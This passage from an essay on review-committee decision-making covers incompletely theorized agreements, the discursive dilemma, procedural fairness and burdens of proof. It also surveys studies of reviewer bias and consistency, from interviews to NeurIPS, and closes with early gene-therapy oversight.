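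People can also agree on an abstraction but disagree about what it requires. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, gives freedom of speech and equality under the law as examples, and considers such agreements crucial to making a constitution. Similarly, legislators who would disagree about nearly every product can all vote for a ban on "unreasonable risk", leaving the officials who apply it to argue about which products it covers.

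A mid-level principle is often more useful to a review body. The three members might all accept that nobody should release an organism that can't be recovered: the economist because a mistake would keep costing money, the lawyer because people not yet born can't consent, and the ecologist because the organism might change the soil for good. This principle covers many more proposals than a verdict on one fenced plot, and the members can adopt it without first agreeing about nature.

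Agreements of this kind save a lot of time, since a committee that had to settle moral philosophy first might never get to review an application. Sunstein also thinks they make society more stable and let people who disagree deeply show each other respect. A member who loses a vote has to accept that one decision, but she doesn't have to give up her religious beliefs.

The agreement offers much less protection when a new kind of case arrives. Suppose the company returns with a strain that works twice as fast and survives frost, and this time the neighbours object. The economist still votes yes, but the lawyer and the ecologist vote no. The lawyer may have believed that the first decision established the neighbours' right to refuse, but the economist would have approved the first trial even if they had objected, and the ecologist did not consider the neighbours at all.

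Precedent won't help the members much either. In Horty's reason model, a board's decision binds it through the reason the board gave. The only reason all three members could accept is that the first trial was beneficial, had the neighbours' consent and could not outlast the winter, so the decision binds them only in later cases with all three features. They would do better to record each member's own reason beside the vote. The company would then know that a hardier strain was likely to divide the committee, though the disagreement would remain.

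### When a proposal passes every criterion and still fails

Before the next application, the members agree on criteria. They will approve a trial only if its risk is contained and it offers a net benefit. They then judge a third bacterium as follows.

| | Is the risk contained? | Is there a net benefit? | Should the trial go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | yes | no | no |
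| Member 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Members 1 and 2 form the majority that thinks the risk is contained, and members 1 and 3 form the majority that sees a net benefit, so only member 1 thinks the trial meets both criteria. As a result, the committee as a whole believes that the trial meets both criteria, that any trial meeting both should go ahead, and that this one should not, even though no member has reasoned badly.

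The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed that when several judges hear a case, the majority view on each question can conflict with the majority view on the outcome. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this a discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that settles one question by answering several others. In one of their examples, the workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do so if the danger is serious, the guard would work, and they can bear the loss. Three workers each reject a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice, even though each condition has a two-to-one majority. A licensing authority that voted on each condition separately could likewise approve a product that none of its members would approve.

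A committee can avoid the contradiction by voting on each criterion and letting the results determine the verdict, in which case it approves the third bacterium. Alternatively, each member can reach a verdict privately and the committee can vote only on that, in which case it rejects the bacterium. The members have to choose a method before they discuss a proposal, because a chair who has heard the discussion can work out which method leads to the result she wants.

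Each method has a drawback. If the members vote on the verdict, they can't tell the company which criterion its trial failed, since for each criterion, most of them think the trial passed. The company then doesn't know how to improve its application, and may reasonably wonder why the committee published criteria. If the members vote on each criterion instead, they can give consistent reasons, but they sometimes approve a trial that most of them oppose.

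Voting on the verdict is also stricter in a case like this. A majority that wants a trial to go ahead must accept both criteria, so any trial that passes a vote on the verdict would also pass a vote on the criteria, while the reverse does not hold. To see how much this matters, suppose that each of the three members judges each criterion correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. At least two of them are then right about a given criterion with probability

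0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 0.90.

If a trial meets both criteria, a committee of three that votes on each criterion separately will approve it about 80% of the time (0.90 × 0.90). A member who judges each criterion correctly 80% of the time would approve it 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so a committee that votes only on the verdict will approve it about 70% of the time. But if the trial offers a net benefit and its risk is not contained, the committee will wrongly approve it in about 9% of cases when it votes on the criteria, against 7% when it votes on the verdict. A committee might therefore prefer to vote on the criteria when it judges harmless and useful devices, but if it fears a permanent release, it could vote on the verdict or require more than a bare majority on containment.

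#### Why a better voting rule does not remove the problem

List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They considered every procedure that combines the members' views into group views and satisfies three conditions. The procedure must work whatever consistent views the members hold, treat all members equally, and treat all questions in the same way, so that the group's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question. If the questions include two criteria and whether both hold, no such procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers that includes everything that follows from it.

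A group therefore has to give something up. It can let the chair settle any contradiction, so that members no longer have an equal say, or it can hope that discussion brings members' views closer together. List and Pettit cite a theorem by List that the contradiction disappears if an odd number of members can be lined up so that, on every question, those who say yes stand at one end and those who say no at the other. This might happen on a committee whose members differed only in how cautious they were, and the middle member's views would then prevail on every question. The refinery committee doesn't fit this pattern, because member 2 is bolder than member 3 about containment and more timid about benefit.

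A committee can also avoid conflicting answers by requiring a larger majority. If it votes on *k* questions, it should adopt an answer only when more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members support it. Fewer than 1/*k* of the members then dissent from each answer, so the dissenters from all *k* answers together are fewer than the whole committee. At least one member therefore accepts every answer, and because that member's views are consistent, the committee's answers are too. A committee of 12 would need nine votes on each question if it had two criteria and a verdict, and 11 if it had six criteria and a verdict. Committees that require this much agreement will often decide nothing, so someone must settle beforehand what happens in that case.

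Before a committee can vote on the criteria, its members must agree on which questions are the criteria. List and Pettit point out that nothing marks a proposition as a premise rather than a conclusion. A member who is surer of her verdict than of any criterion will want to revise the criterion when the two conflict. In that respect, the choice between voting on the criteria and voting on the verdict repeats the disagreement between Chisholm's methodists and particularists, though a committee has to settle it by its next meeting.

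### The same criteria with different weights

The criteria for the bacterium needed only yes-or-no answers, but members often have to compare proposals that do well on one criterion and badly on another. *Why Do Research Ethics Committees Disagree with Each Other?* (Foster, 1995) lists what such committees look for: a sensible question that the study can answer, no unnecessary harm, and respect for the participants' autonomy. If a proposal can't meet all three, members have to balance one moral claim against another.

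Suppose a foundation can pay for a trial of only one of two brain implants. Two members of its board agree that only safety and benefit matter, and they agree on the scores. Implant A gets 9 out of 10 for safety and 4 for benefit, while B gets 5 for safety and 9 for benefit. The first member weights safety at 0.7 and benefit at 0.3, so A scores higher, by 7.5 to 6.2. The second weights safety at 0.4 and benefit at 0.6, so B scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.0. A scores higher only when the weight on safety is above 5/9, or about 0.56.

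These two members already agree on the evidence about the implants, so more of it would not settle their disagreement. They could agree on weights in advance, but few people know how much a point of safety is worth to them until they have some implants to compare. A threshold may be easier to agree on. If the foundation won't fund anything that scores below 6 for safety, B is excluded whatever weight the second member gives to benefit. She may reject that threshold once she realises it excludes B, which is one reason to set it before the applications arrive.

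### Agreeing on how to decide

People who can't agree on how much weight to give different considerations may still agree on a fair way to choose. The best-known such method is accountability for reasonableness, which the American philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed for organisations that decide which treatments to pay for. Rid's *Justice and procedure* adapts one of Daniels's examples. A provider considers an expensive chemotherapy that gives two more months of life to about 60% of patients with no other options. It could pay for this last chance or spend the money on treatments that would do more good for other people. Daniels's general principle, that health care should protect people's fair share of opportunity, does not determine which choice is right.

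He and Sabin ask that the provider's process satisfy four conditions, which *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* sets out in a study of a Ugandan hospital:

- Relevance: decisions rest on reasons that "fair-minded" people, who want terms they can justify to one another, would agree are relevant.
- Publicity: anyone can find out what the provider decided and why.
- Appeals: people can challenge a decision, and the provider can revise it when they raise something new.
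- Enforcement: the provider or a public authority makes sure that the process meets the other conditions.

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on treatments, and its Dutch counterpart have drawn on this approach, according to *Integrating health technology assessment and the right to health*. The refinery committee could also adopt it by publishing its reasons for refusing the hardier strain, excluding any member's dislike of the company from those reasons, and hearing an appeal if the company found a way to kill the bacterium. The economist and the ecologist could agree to this procedure while still disagreeing about ethics.

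These conditions still allow inconsistent decisions. Rid imagines a provider that pays for the chemotherapy in the first half of the year because it gives priority to desperate patients, and refuses in the second half because it now gives priority to the best results. Each decision could rest on a relevant reason, and the provider could publish both. She therefore proposes a further condition of consistency. She also wants a clearly specified voting procedure, since Daniels says only that a majority, or perhaps a larger majority, should decide. The choice of procedure can change the committee's decision, as the case of the third bacterium showed.

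#### Telling people beforehand

Publishing a reason afterwards helps the next applicant more than the present one. Lon Fuller thought people were entitled to know the rules before they acted. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he imagined a king named Rex who tries to reform his country's law. Rex has little practice in making general rules, so he first judges each dispute himself, hoping that a pattern will emerge, but none does. He then writes a code but keeps it secret, as the United States government has done with its framework for reviewing AI models. When his subjects complain, he offers to decide each year's disputes at the start of the following year, with full reasons and the benefit of hindsight. They reply that they need to know the rules in advance.

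Fuller drew eight requirements from Rex's failures, including that rules should be general, public and clear, apply to future conduct, and not change so often that nobody can plan. A review body judging the first brain implant may not know enough to write such rules about implants, but it can still announce which documents it will read, how it votes, who has to prove what, and what happens if members can't decide.

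#### Who has to prove what

A precautionary default puts the burden of proof on the applicant, but a body can also put it on those who object. Suppose every member of a board thinks an implant is 80% likely to be safe. If the company has to show that the implant is at least 95% likely to be safe, the board refuses it. If objectors have to show that it is more likely than not to be dangerous, the board approves it. The members agree about the evidence in both cases, so the decision depends on who has the burden of proof.

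A body also needs a default for when its members disagree. Suppose a committee of 12 votes eight to four in favour of a device. If approval needs nine votes, the device stays off the market. If refusal needs nine, the device goes on sale, and it would do so even if the eight had voted against it. The US Food and Drug Administration has different defaults for testing a drug and selling it. A company may usually begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it files its plan unless the agency objects, although an ethics committee must also agree. It may not sell the drug until the agency approves it. The difference makes sense because a first trial exposes a few closely watched volunteers, whereas a sale may expose millions of people.

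### Whether procedure is really neutral

Critics object that these procedures bring in by the back door the moral judgements they were supposed to make unnecessary. The burden of proof is a good example. Suppose an implant does an amount of good *B* if it is safe and an amount of harm *H* if it isn't, and that *p* is the probability that it is safe. Approval does more good than harm on average only if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means that

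*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*).

The board should require a probability of benefit above 50% if the harm would be as large as the benefit, and above 90% if the harm would be nine times as large. So members who agree on a burden of proof have in effect agreed on how bad it is to approve a harmful technology compared with rejecting a beneficial one.

Relevance raises the same difficulty. Rid finds one of Daniels's definitions circular, because it defines relevant reasons as those that fair-minded people accept, and fair-minded people as those who look for reasons they can accept as relevant. She interprets relevance as a substantive test that rules out decisions that violate fair opportunity but leaves several others open. *The ethical canary* adds that people disagree reasonably about procedures as well as principles, and that critics have challenged the exclusion of some kinds of reason, including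 those based on faith. A believer whose reasons are excluded may not see the process as neutral.

A body may also follow its procedure carefully and still do something terrible. Seattle's dialysis committee could have met all four of Daniels and Sabin's conditions, since in 1962 many fair-minded people might have agreed that a steady job and a family were relevant to choosing patients. Hart made a similar objection to Fuller, who had called his eight requirements the inner morality of law. Hart replied that poisoners also have principles for doing their work well, but nobody calls these the morality of poisoning. *An ethical analysis of policy dialogues* argues that a legitimate process can't ensure a good outcome, so people must also judge what the participants said and what resulted.

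Defenders reply that procedure is meant to make a decision legitimate, not right. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* draws this distinction. Someone who believes a defendant is guilty can still accept his acquittal as legitimate if the trial was fair. He may go on saying that the jury was wrong, but he has no right to lock the man up himself. Similarly, an applicant who loses before a fair committee can think the decision was wrong and still accept it as legitimate.

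A second reply comes from Rid's own account of the ways a procedure can be just. A fair roulette wheel makes any result just, because nobody deserved the money more beforehand. Having the person who cuts a cake take the last piece produces equal shares, which people already considered fair. A criminal trial aims at a correct verdict but sometimes fails to reach one. Accountability for reasonableness fits none of these, so Rid calls it "constrained pure procedural justice", in which a principle excludes some outcomes as unjust and a fair process selects among the rest.

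On this view, the critics are right that a procedure includes some value judgments, but it needs much less than a complete ranking of values. A committee might rule out trials on unwilling people and releases that nobody can contain, then let its procedure choose among the remaining proposals. People who disagree about nearly everything else may well accept those two exclusions. The Seattle committee's mistake would then be that it ruled out too little.

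Appeals are less useful when a decision cannot be undone. A patient who is denied a drug may win it on appeal, though she could die before the appeal is decided. If a committee wrongly approves a bacterium that then spreads across a continent, an appeal will not help the people who live there. The harder a committee's decisions are to correct, the more its members must agree beforehand on what they will never permit.

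### Whether committees may differ

Research ethics committees sometimes give opposite answers to the same proposal. In 2004, three British ethicists, Sarah Edwards, Richard Ashcroft and Simon Kirchin, defended such differences. They argued that committees may reflect the differences between their communities, that some values have no common scale for deciding which answer is best, and that committees owe applicants a fair process, whatever its result. If a study offers healthy volunteers a good deal of money to run a small risk of serious injury, one committee may worry about their safety and another may worry that rejecting the study would treat adults as children, and neither is obviously mistaken.

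The opposing demand is that committees treat like cases alike. A researcher refused in Leeds can fairly ask why the same study is acceptable in Bristol, and volunteers can ask why their protection depends on where they live or which members attended the meeting. In *The job of ‘ethics committees’*, Moore and Donnelly (2018) propose that committees stop judging whether research is ethical and only check whether a proposal is consistent with an established code, which the authorities would write. They argue that this is more practical, lets everyone see the standard, and separates the people who make the rules from those who apply them.

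A published code would remove some of the variation and answer Fuller's complaint. But a code that forbids "unreasonable" risks would leave the committees in Leeds and Bristol as free to disagree as before, and a code with precise limits won't cover whatever its writers failed to imagine. A committee limited to the precise code could only let the first memory stimulator through without comment or send it back to the authorities. Some variation is also useful, because if every committee applied one official view of acceptable risk, none could object if the officials who wrote it were too eager to attract research.

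Differences among the members of one committee are mostly an advantage, because the lawyer asks about the neighbours when the ecologist forgets them. Rid's example shows that this does not justify a single committee changing its weights from month to month. Differences between committees are harder to judge. Rid agrees with Daniels that two providers may weigh the same considerations differently without being unfair, if each follows a fair process. That seems acceptable for the study with paid volunteers, since the only people at risk have consented to it.

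Disagreement between committees is much less acceptable if one approval puts everyone at risk. Suppose ten countries each have a committee that could license the release of a modified virus, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it. If a company applies to all ten and they judge independently, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Nine careful committees can't protect their own citizens if the tenth approves the release, so for technologies that spread, committees need to agree with one another as well as among their own members.

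## What studies show about stating criteria first

Committees that adopt the same criteria for releasing a modified virus may still disagree about what those criteria require. A committee's members may also bend its criteria to favour an applicant they like. Researchers have tested how often people do these things, but mostly by studying people who judged job candidates, grant applications or scientific papers rather than technologies.

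The studies measure three outcomes, which are bias, consistency and correctness. A decision is biased if something that should be irrelevant, such as an applicant's sex or fame, pushes it in one direction. Decisions are consistent if different people reach the same verdict on the same case. Researchers can check whether a decision is correct only if they have separate evidence, such as how well a new employee later does the job.

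Suppose a board receives 100 implants, of which 50 are safe. If it refuses them all, it is unbiased and perfectly consistent but wrong about half of them. If it tosses a coin for each, it is still unbiased and wrong about half, but a second board doing the same would disagree with it on about 50 implants. A third board that approved every safe implant and five dangerous ones, all five from famous companies, would be right about 95 of the 100 but still biased.

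Experiments also show that the number of errors people make can change independently of which group those errors favour. *Reducing discrimination* gives the example of an admissions officer who reads each application only long enough to form a general impression. Some of the measures the researchers tested changed only the number of errors, while one changed only which group they favoured.

### Fitting the criteria to the candidate

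The psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen came closest to testing the argument for prior criteria in *Constructed Criteria* (2005). They asked students to assess candidates for chief of police. Some candidates were streetwise but had little formal education, and others were well educated but had less street experience. The researchers varied which background went with a man's name and which with a woman's.

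The students tended to favour the man for police chief because they changed their view of the job to suit him, not because they thought he was more streetwise or better educated than a woman with the same record. If he was educated, they thought a police chief needed education, and if he was streetwise, they thought education mattered less. When the job was professor of women's studies, they adjusted the criteria in favour of the woman.

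In the last of the three experiments, some students had to commit to criteria before they learned the candidates' sex, and the preference for the man disappeared. This supports the third premise of the argument for prior criteria, that people who choose their criteria while judging can fit them to the verdict they want. It also suggests they can do so without noticing.

The experiment measured only bias, not whether students who committed to criteria beforehand would have appointed better police chiefs. Committing beforehand would keep a student from adjusting her criteria to suit a man's education even if those criteria were poor, such as requiring a chief to be tall. The samples were also small enough that the experiment could easily have missed a modest bias, so the preference that "disappeared" may only have shrunk.

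The students also committed themselves before they knew which candidate they would want to favour, which review bodies often can't do. The British fertility authority already had the Hashmis' request when it drew up its rules on tissue typing. European legislators were better placed because they set limits for gene-edited plants two years before the first application could arrive, although they may have known which companies hoped to apply. Committee members who already know the applicant's name when they agree on criteria lose much of the protection the students had, even if they don't vote until afterwards.

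#### Respectable reasons

In *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004) studied how people justify their choices. As Payne and Cameron (2015) recount in *Divided Minds, Divided Morals*, participants chose whom to hire as a construction foreman. Two candidates stood out, one with more education and the other with more experience, and the researchers varied which of them was the man. Most participants chose the man. They usually cited his education, but when the woman was better educated, they cited his experience instead.

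Either reason is respectable, so a reader could detect the bias only by comparing the explanations people gave for different pairs of candidates. Norton and colleagues ran six studies and found people justifying their choices this way in university admissions as well as hiring, and over race as well as sex. Sometimes people did it to favour a group they did not belong to. In the later studies, according to Payne and Cameron, deciding this way also impaired people's memory of the criteria they had used, so a committee that wants an honest record of its reasons should probably write them down at the time.

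Norton, Sommers and colleagues (2006), in *Mixed Motives and Racial Bias*, found that people's reasons sometimes arose while they were still evaluating the candidates, rather than as excuses invented after choosing. A member may therefore sincerely believe that experience decided her choice. Daniels and Sabin's conditions of relevance and publicity would not expose any bias, since she publishes a relevant reason each time.

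These experiments can't identify which individual reviewers are biased. *The judgment bias task* (2018) criticises studies that take a single response from each participant and compare groups, and uses the 2004 research as an example. Such a study may show that a group favours men, but it can't show which participants do, because some of those who chose the experienced man would have chosen an experienced woman too. To check whether a particular member of a review body was biased, an auditor would need many of that member's decisions.

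Some samples show little bias to begin with. Watkins (2022), in *Gender and race effects on job candidate evaluation over time*, gave 661 people information about a job applicant in stages and found little bias by sex or race in their hiring decisions. She was not testing prior criteria, but her result is a reminder that agreeing on criteria can remove a bias only where one exists. Technology reviewers are more likely to care about a famous laboratory or a rival's project than about the applicant's sex. A company board that judges its own firm's product has a stronger motive for bias than the study participants had, and the applicant's identity cannot be hidden from it.

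### Interviews with set questions

Employers have collected far more evidence on whether structure leads to correct decisions. In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every candidate the same questions and usually scores the answers on a fixed scale. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer decides what to ask as the conversation goes on. Researchers compare interview scores with job performance, measured later for new hires or at about the same time for existing staff. They report the result as a correlation, called the validity, which is 0 if the scores don't predict performance and 1 if they predict it perfectly.

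Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, combined earlier analyses and put the average validity at 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. If scores and performance both follow the familiar bell curve, a correlation *r* can be turned into the probability that the better-scoring of two random candidates is also the better worker:

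1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

By this estimate, an employer choosing between two people would pick the better worker about 64% of the time using a structured interview, 56% using an unstructured one, and 50% by tossing a coin. Structure makes a real difference, but an employer using a structured interview would still pick the worse worker more than a third of the time.

Both estimates are lower than the 0.51 and 0.38 that textbooks had long repeated. An employer observes only the people it hired, whose scores vary less than those of all applicants, and this lowers the measured correlation. Earlier analysts corrected for this effect, but they took the size of the correction from studies of applicants and also applied it to studies of existing staff. The effect is small in most studies of existing staff because the employer had hired them by some other method. Sackett and colleagues removed the unjustified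 part of the correction.

The averages make the advantage of structured interviews look more certain than it is. They combine an analysis from 1994 with one from 2014. After the new corrections, the older analysis gives a validity of 0.37 for structured interviews and 0.27 for unstructured ones. The newer one gives 0.45 and 0.18, a gap nearly three times as wide. Results also vary between workplaces. In about a tenth of settings, the validity of a structured interview is probably below 0.18, which is lower than the average for unstructured interviews.

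It is also hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from settling criteria first, because employers that adopt structured interviews often study the job, train their interviewers and have them take notes at the same time. Employers were not assigned a method at random, so those that chose structured interviews may differ from the rest in other ways too. In most of the studies, an interviewer's judgment counts as correct if it matches a supervisor's later rating, which may reflect the supervisor's prejudices.

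Sackett and colleagues also report the gap between white and Black candidates' average scores on each method, in standard deviations. A gap doesn't prove bias, because candidates may have had unequal schooling, but it affects who gets hired.

| Method of selection | Validity | Gap between white and Black candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Test of cognitive ability | 0.31 | 0.79 |
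| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Years of job experience | 0.07 | 0.49 |

An employer that replaced unstructured interviews with ability tests would make better predictions on average, but would also widen the gap between the two groups. An employer that set years of experience as its criterion would be almost perfectly consistent, because any two clerks would count the same number of years, but it would learn almost nothing about who would do the job well.

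Some criteria work better than others. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, point out that the hiring methods that best predict job performance are mostly specific to a particular job, such as tests of job knowledge or interviews that ask what a candidate did in a certain situation. General measures of personality and ability tend to do worse. By analogy, a committee reviewing soil bacteria would do better to ask how long the strain survives frost than to score it for "environmental responsibility". But employers can write good questions because they have watched thousands of people do the job. A committee facing the first technology of its kind has no such experience, and may never find out whether the proposals it refused would have turned out well.

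### The same categories, different answers

American review boards have had common written criteria for research on children since 1983. Under the federal regulations, a board may approve a study that offers the child no benefit if the risk is minimal, meaning no greater than the risks of daily life or routine examinations. It may also approve such a study under stricter conditions if the risk is a "minor increase" over minimal. If the risk is higher still, only the federal government can allow the study, after consulting experts.

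In *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards for Pediatric Research?* (2004), Seema Shah and her colleagues telephoned 188 randomly selected chairs of these boards and asked them to sort a list of procedures into the federal risk categories. A single blood draw was the only procedure that a majority (81%) called minimal risk. For an electromyogram, in which a doctor may put needles into a muscle to record its electrical activity, 53% chose one of the two lower categories and 41% chose the highest.

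The chairs divided most evenly over allergy skin tests. Of the 188, 43 called the risk minimal, 81 a minor increase and 51 more than that. The measure here is simply the share of chairs who chose each category, but it can be turned into a measure of agreement. If we pick two of these 175 chairs at random, the chance that they chose the same category is

(43/175)² + (81/175)² + (51/175)² ≈ 0.36.

Chairs who picked one of the three categories by rolling a die would have agreed a third of the time.

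Because of the regress of rules, somebody must always judge whether a case falls under a category. Shah's survey shows how much experienced people can differ in those judgements, even when they use identical wording. The differences had serious consequences, because one board might approve the skin test in a study with no benefit to the children, while another would have to refer the researcher to Washington.

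The survey measured consistency rather than correctness, because nobody established the true risk of each procedure for it. Low agreement still limits how many chairs can have been correct. If a skin test on the same healthy child belongs in only one category, at most 81 of the 188 chairs, or 43%, can have been right. Even perfect agreement would not have shown that the chairs were right, because they could all have chosen the same wrong category.

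The survey may exaggerate how often whole boards would disagree. Chairs answered alone and from a short description, while a board reads a full protocol and discusses it. A board can also make a risky study safer by demanding changes, so boards with different views of the original plan can still reach the same decision.

### Two panels for the same work

Reviewers who read complete applications don't necessarily agree either. The US National Institutes of Health asks scientists to score grant applications from 1 to 9 using published criteria, such as the importance of the problem and the soundness of the methods. Elizabeth Pier and her colleagues imitated this process in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), with 43 experienced reviewers and 25 real applications for cancer research.

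Pier and her colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. It would be 1 if reviewers always agreed on an application's score and some applications scored higher than others, and 0 if scores depended entirely on who read the application. They estimated it at 0, which means two reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than their scores for different ones.

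A reviewer who listed more weaknesses in an application tended to give it a worse score, so the reviewers were not scoring at random. But they listed different weaknesses and, although they shared the same criteria, applied different thresholds, so one reviewer might treat as fatal a weakness that another considered minor.

The result probably overstates the problem, because the institutes had eventually funded all 25 applications. If two people mark only essays that deserve an A, their marks may hardly correlate even if both can tell an A from an F. Elena Erosheva, Patrícia Martinková and Carole Lee made this objection in *When zero may not be zero* (2021), and showed with other grant reviews that estimates of agreement fall when analysts keep only the best applications. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether reviewers can recognise a hopeless application, but it suggests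 that choosing among good ones depends heavily on who reads them.

Discussion doesn't solve this. Using the same mock panels, Pier and her colleagues report in *Your comments are meaner than your score* (2017) that discussion increased agreement within panels but reduced it between them. Each panel had apparently developed its own idea of what a given score meant, much as review boards build up local precedents. Someone watching only one panel might have taken its growing agreement as a sign that its members were getting closer to the truth.

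#### The NeurIPS experiments

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has twice sent a sample of its submissions to two separate committees. Both committees used the same instructions and review form, and neither knew the other's decisions. In 2014, they disagreed on whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. In 2021, when far more people were submitting papers, the organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23%.

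Two committees that reject most papers, as these did, will agree on most of them even if they choose at random, so disagreement on a quarter of the papers is more substantial than it may sound. If each committee accepted a share *p* of the papers by lottery, they would disagree on 2*p*(1 − *p*) of them, which is about 35% when *p* is 22.5%, roughly the acceptance rate in these experiments. Another useful measure is the share of papers accepted by one committee that the other rejected. This equals *d*/(2*p*), where *d* is the share of all papers on which the committees disagree.

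| | Papers on which the committees disagreed | Accepted papers that the other committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26% | about 57% |
| 2021 | 23% | about 51% |
| Lottery | 35% | about 77% |

The committees did better than a lottery, but a paper accepted by one committee had only about an even chance of being accepted by the other. If each paper had one correct verdict, one committee must have been wrong whenever the two disagreed, so in 2021 the committees were wrong about at least 11.5% of the papers on average. The true share may be much higher, because both committees could make the same mistake.

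Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 conference, later examined whether its reviewers had judged papers correctly. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) compares the reviewers' scores with how often each paper had since been cited. Higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers that were published elsewhere, but not among accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a rough measure of quality, since a mistaken paper can be widely cited and acceptance by NeurIPS may itself attract readers. But the result fits the criticism of the grant study, that reviewers may agree about bad work while disagreeing about which good work is best.

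A review body that only has to stop clearly dangerous projects may therefore do better than these figures suggest. Conference committees must rank papers of similar quality because places are limited, whereas a licensing authority can approve every safe device. But the authority's mistakes may be harder to undo, since a paper rejected by NeurIPS can go to another conference, while a technology may be impossible to recall after its release.

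#### Shared examples

These studies show that people can share criteria and still disagree, but they do not show that criteria are useless. Testing that would require comparing reviewers who had criteria with reviewers who had none. Education researchers have made this comparison more often than researchers who study ethics committees. In *The use of scoring rubrics* (2007), Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies of scoring guides for students' work. They concluded that the guides can make marking more consistent, particularly if they cover a specific topic, score each aspect of the work separately, and come with examples or training for the markers. But the guides do not by themselves ensure that the marks are valid, meaning that they reflect the ability the teacher wants to measure.

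The value of examples fits Geach's view that people need to agree on either examples or a definition to discuss a concept, and it suggests that having both is better. If the 188 chairs had studied a few procedures the government had already classified, along with its reasons, they might have agreed more about the skin test. They could still have been wrong about it, because they would have learned any mistakes in the government's examples.

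### Criteria that change during grading

In all these studies, either the criteria existed before the reviewers began or the researchers treated a change of criteria as a fault. Shreya Shankar and her colleagues, however, saw people change their criteria, apparently for good reasons. Their *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) is about developers who need to check the output of a large language model, an AI system that produces text. Developers can use a second model to check the output, but they first have to specify what counts as good. The researchers built a tool called EvalGen that suggests criteria, has the user grade a sample of outputs, and then picks automatic checks that match those grades.

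Shankar and her colleagues studied nine professionals who graded a model's outputs. The professionals needed criteria in order to grade, but grading also helped them discover what their criteria were. They wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing criteria as they saw more outputs. The researchers call this criteria drift, and argue that some criteria depend on the particular outputs a person has seen, so nobody could write them all down beforehand.

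This resembles the reviewer who knew only vaccines and listed permanence as an advantage until the first brain implant arrived. But only nine people used one tool briefly, so the study can't establish how common the problem is or how long it lasts. The participants might have settled on stable criteria after a few hundred more outputs. The study also did not establish that the later criteria were better. Some participants reinterpreted a criterion to fit what the model was already doing, perhaps because they had realised their demand was unreasonable, or perhaps because they had got used to poor work.

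Annalisa Szymanski and her colleagues followed this up in *Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2024). They compared the criteria people set before seeing a model's outputs with those they set afterwards. They too found that people revised their criteria, but they still recommend involving experts early. Neither study compared the final decisions with a known right answer or checked whether people who had revised their criteria agreed with one another more.

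These findings are in some tension with Uhlmann and Cohen's. The students who could choose their criteria while judging used this freedom to favour a man, while the developers used it at least partly to correct an incomplete list. The developers also had no obvious favourite, although a developer with a deadline may well want her model to pass.

A committee could develop its criteria by practising before it accepts real applications. Its members could judge a set of old or invented applications with the applicants' names removed, revise the criteria as they went, and then judge the whole set again under the final version. If members later found that a real application required a new criterion, they could add it and reconsider the earlier decisions it affected. Having to reconsider those decisions would make it harder for a member to change a criterion just to help one applicant, but this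 only works for decisions the committee can still reverse.

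## Gene therapy, altered flu viruses and climate experiments under review

The American committee that first reviewed human gene therapy had time to practise before its first real application, which few committees have. It finished its list of questions in 1985 and approved its first study in 1988. Other reviewers had less to start from. In 2011, an American board had to advise on whether journals should publish the details of altered flu viruses, with no agreed level of risk at which to advise against publication. The same year, a British panel judged a climate experiment by five criteria that its funders had just set. At Harvard, a committee overseeing a similar experiment had to write its own framework first.

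### A questionnaire for gene therapy

In gene therapy, doctors put a working gene into the cells of a patient whose own copy is faulty. Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, caused a scandal with an early attempt in 1980, when he treated two patients abroad for an inherited blood disorder. The lawyer Areen (1985) reports in *Regulating Human Gene Therapy* that Cline's data gave little reason to expect success, and that he had not told the patients or his university's review board that he would use recombinant DNA.

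The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) in 1974, when scientists feared that altered bacteria might escape from laboratories. In 1982 a presidential commission suggested that the RAC should review gene therapy experiments. The RAC agreed, and in 1984 NIH appointed a working group of four laboratory scientists, three clinicians, three ethicists, three lawyers and two public policy experts. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi, 2021) traces what the group wrote. Walters was one of the group's ethicists.

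Review boards already had a procedure for judging these trials and a general standard to apply. Federal regulations allowed them to approve research only if the risks to participants were reasonable in relation to the expected benefits. Areen, who also served on the working group, complained that boards had no guidance on applying this standard to experiments at the frontier of science.

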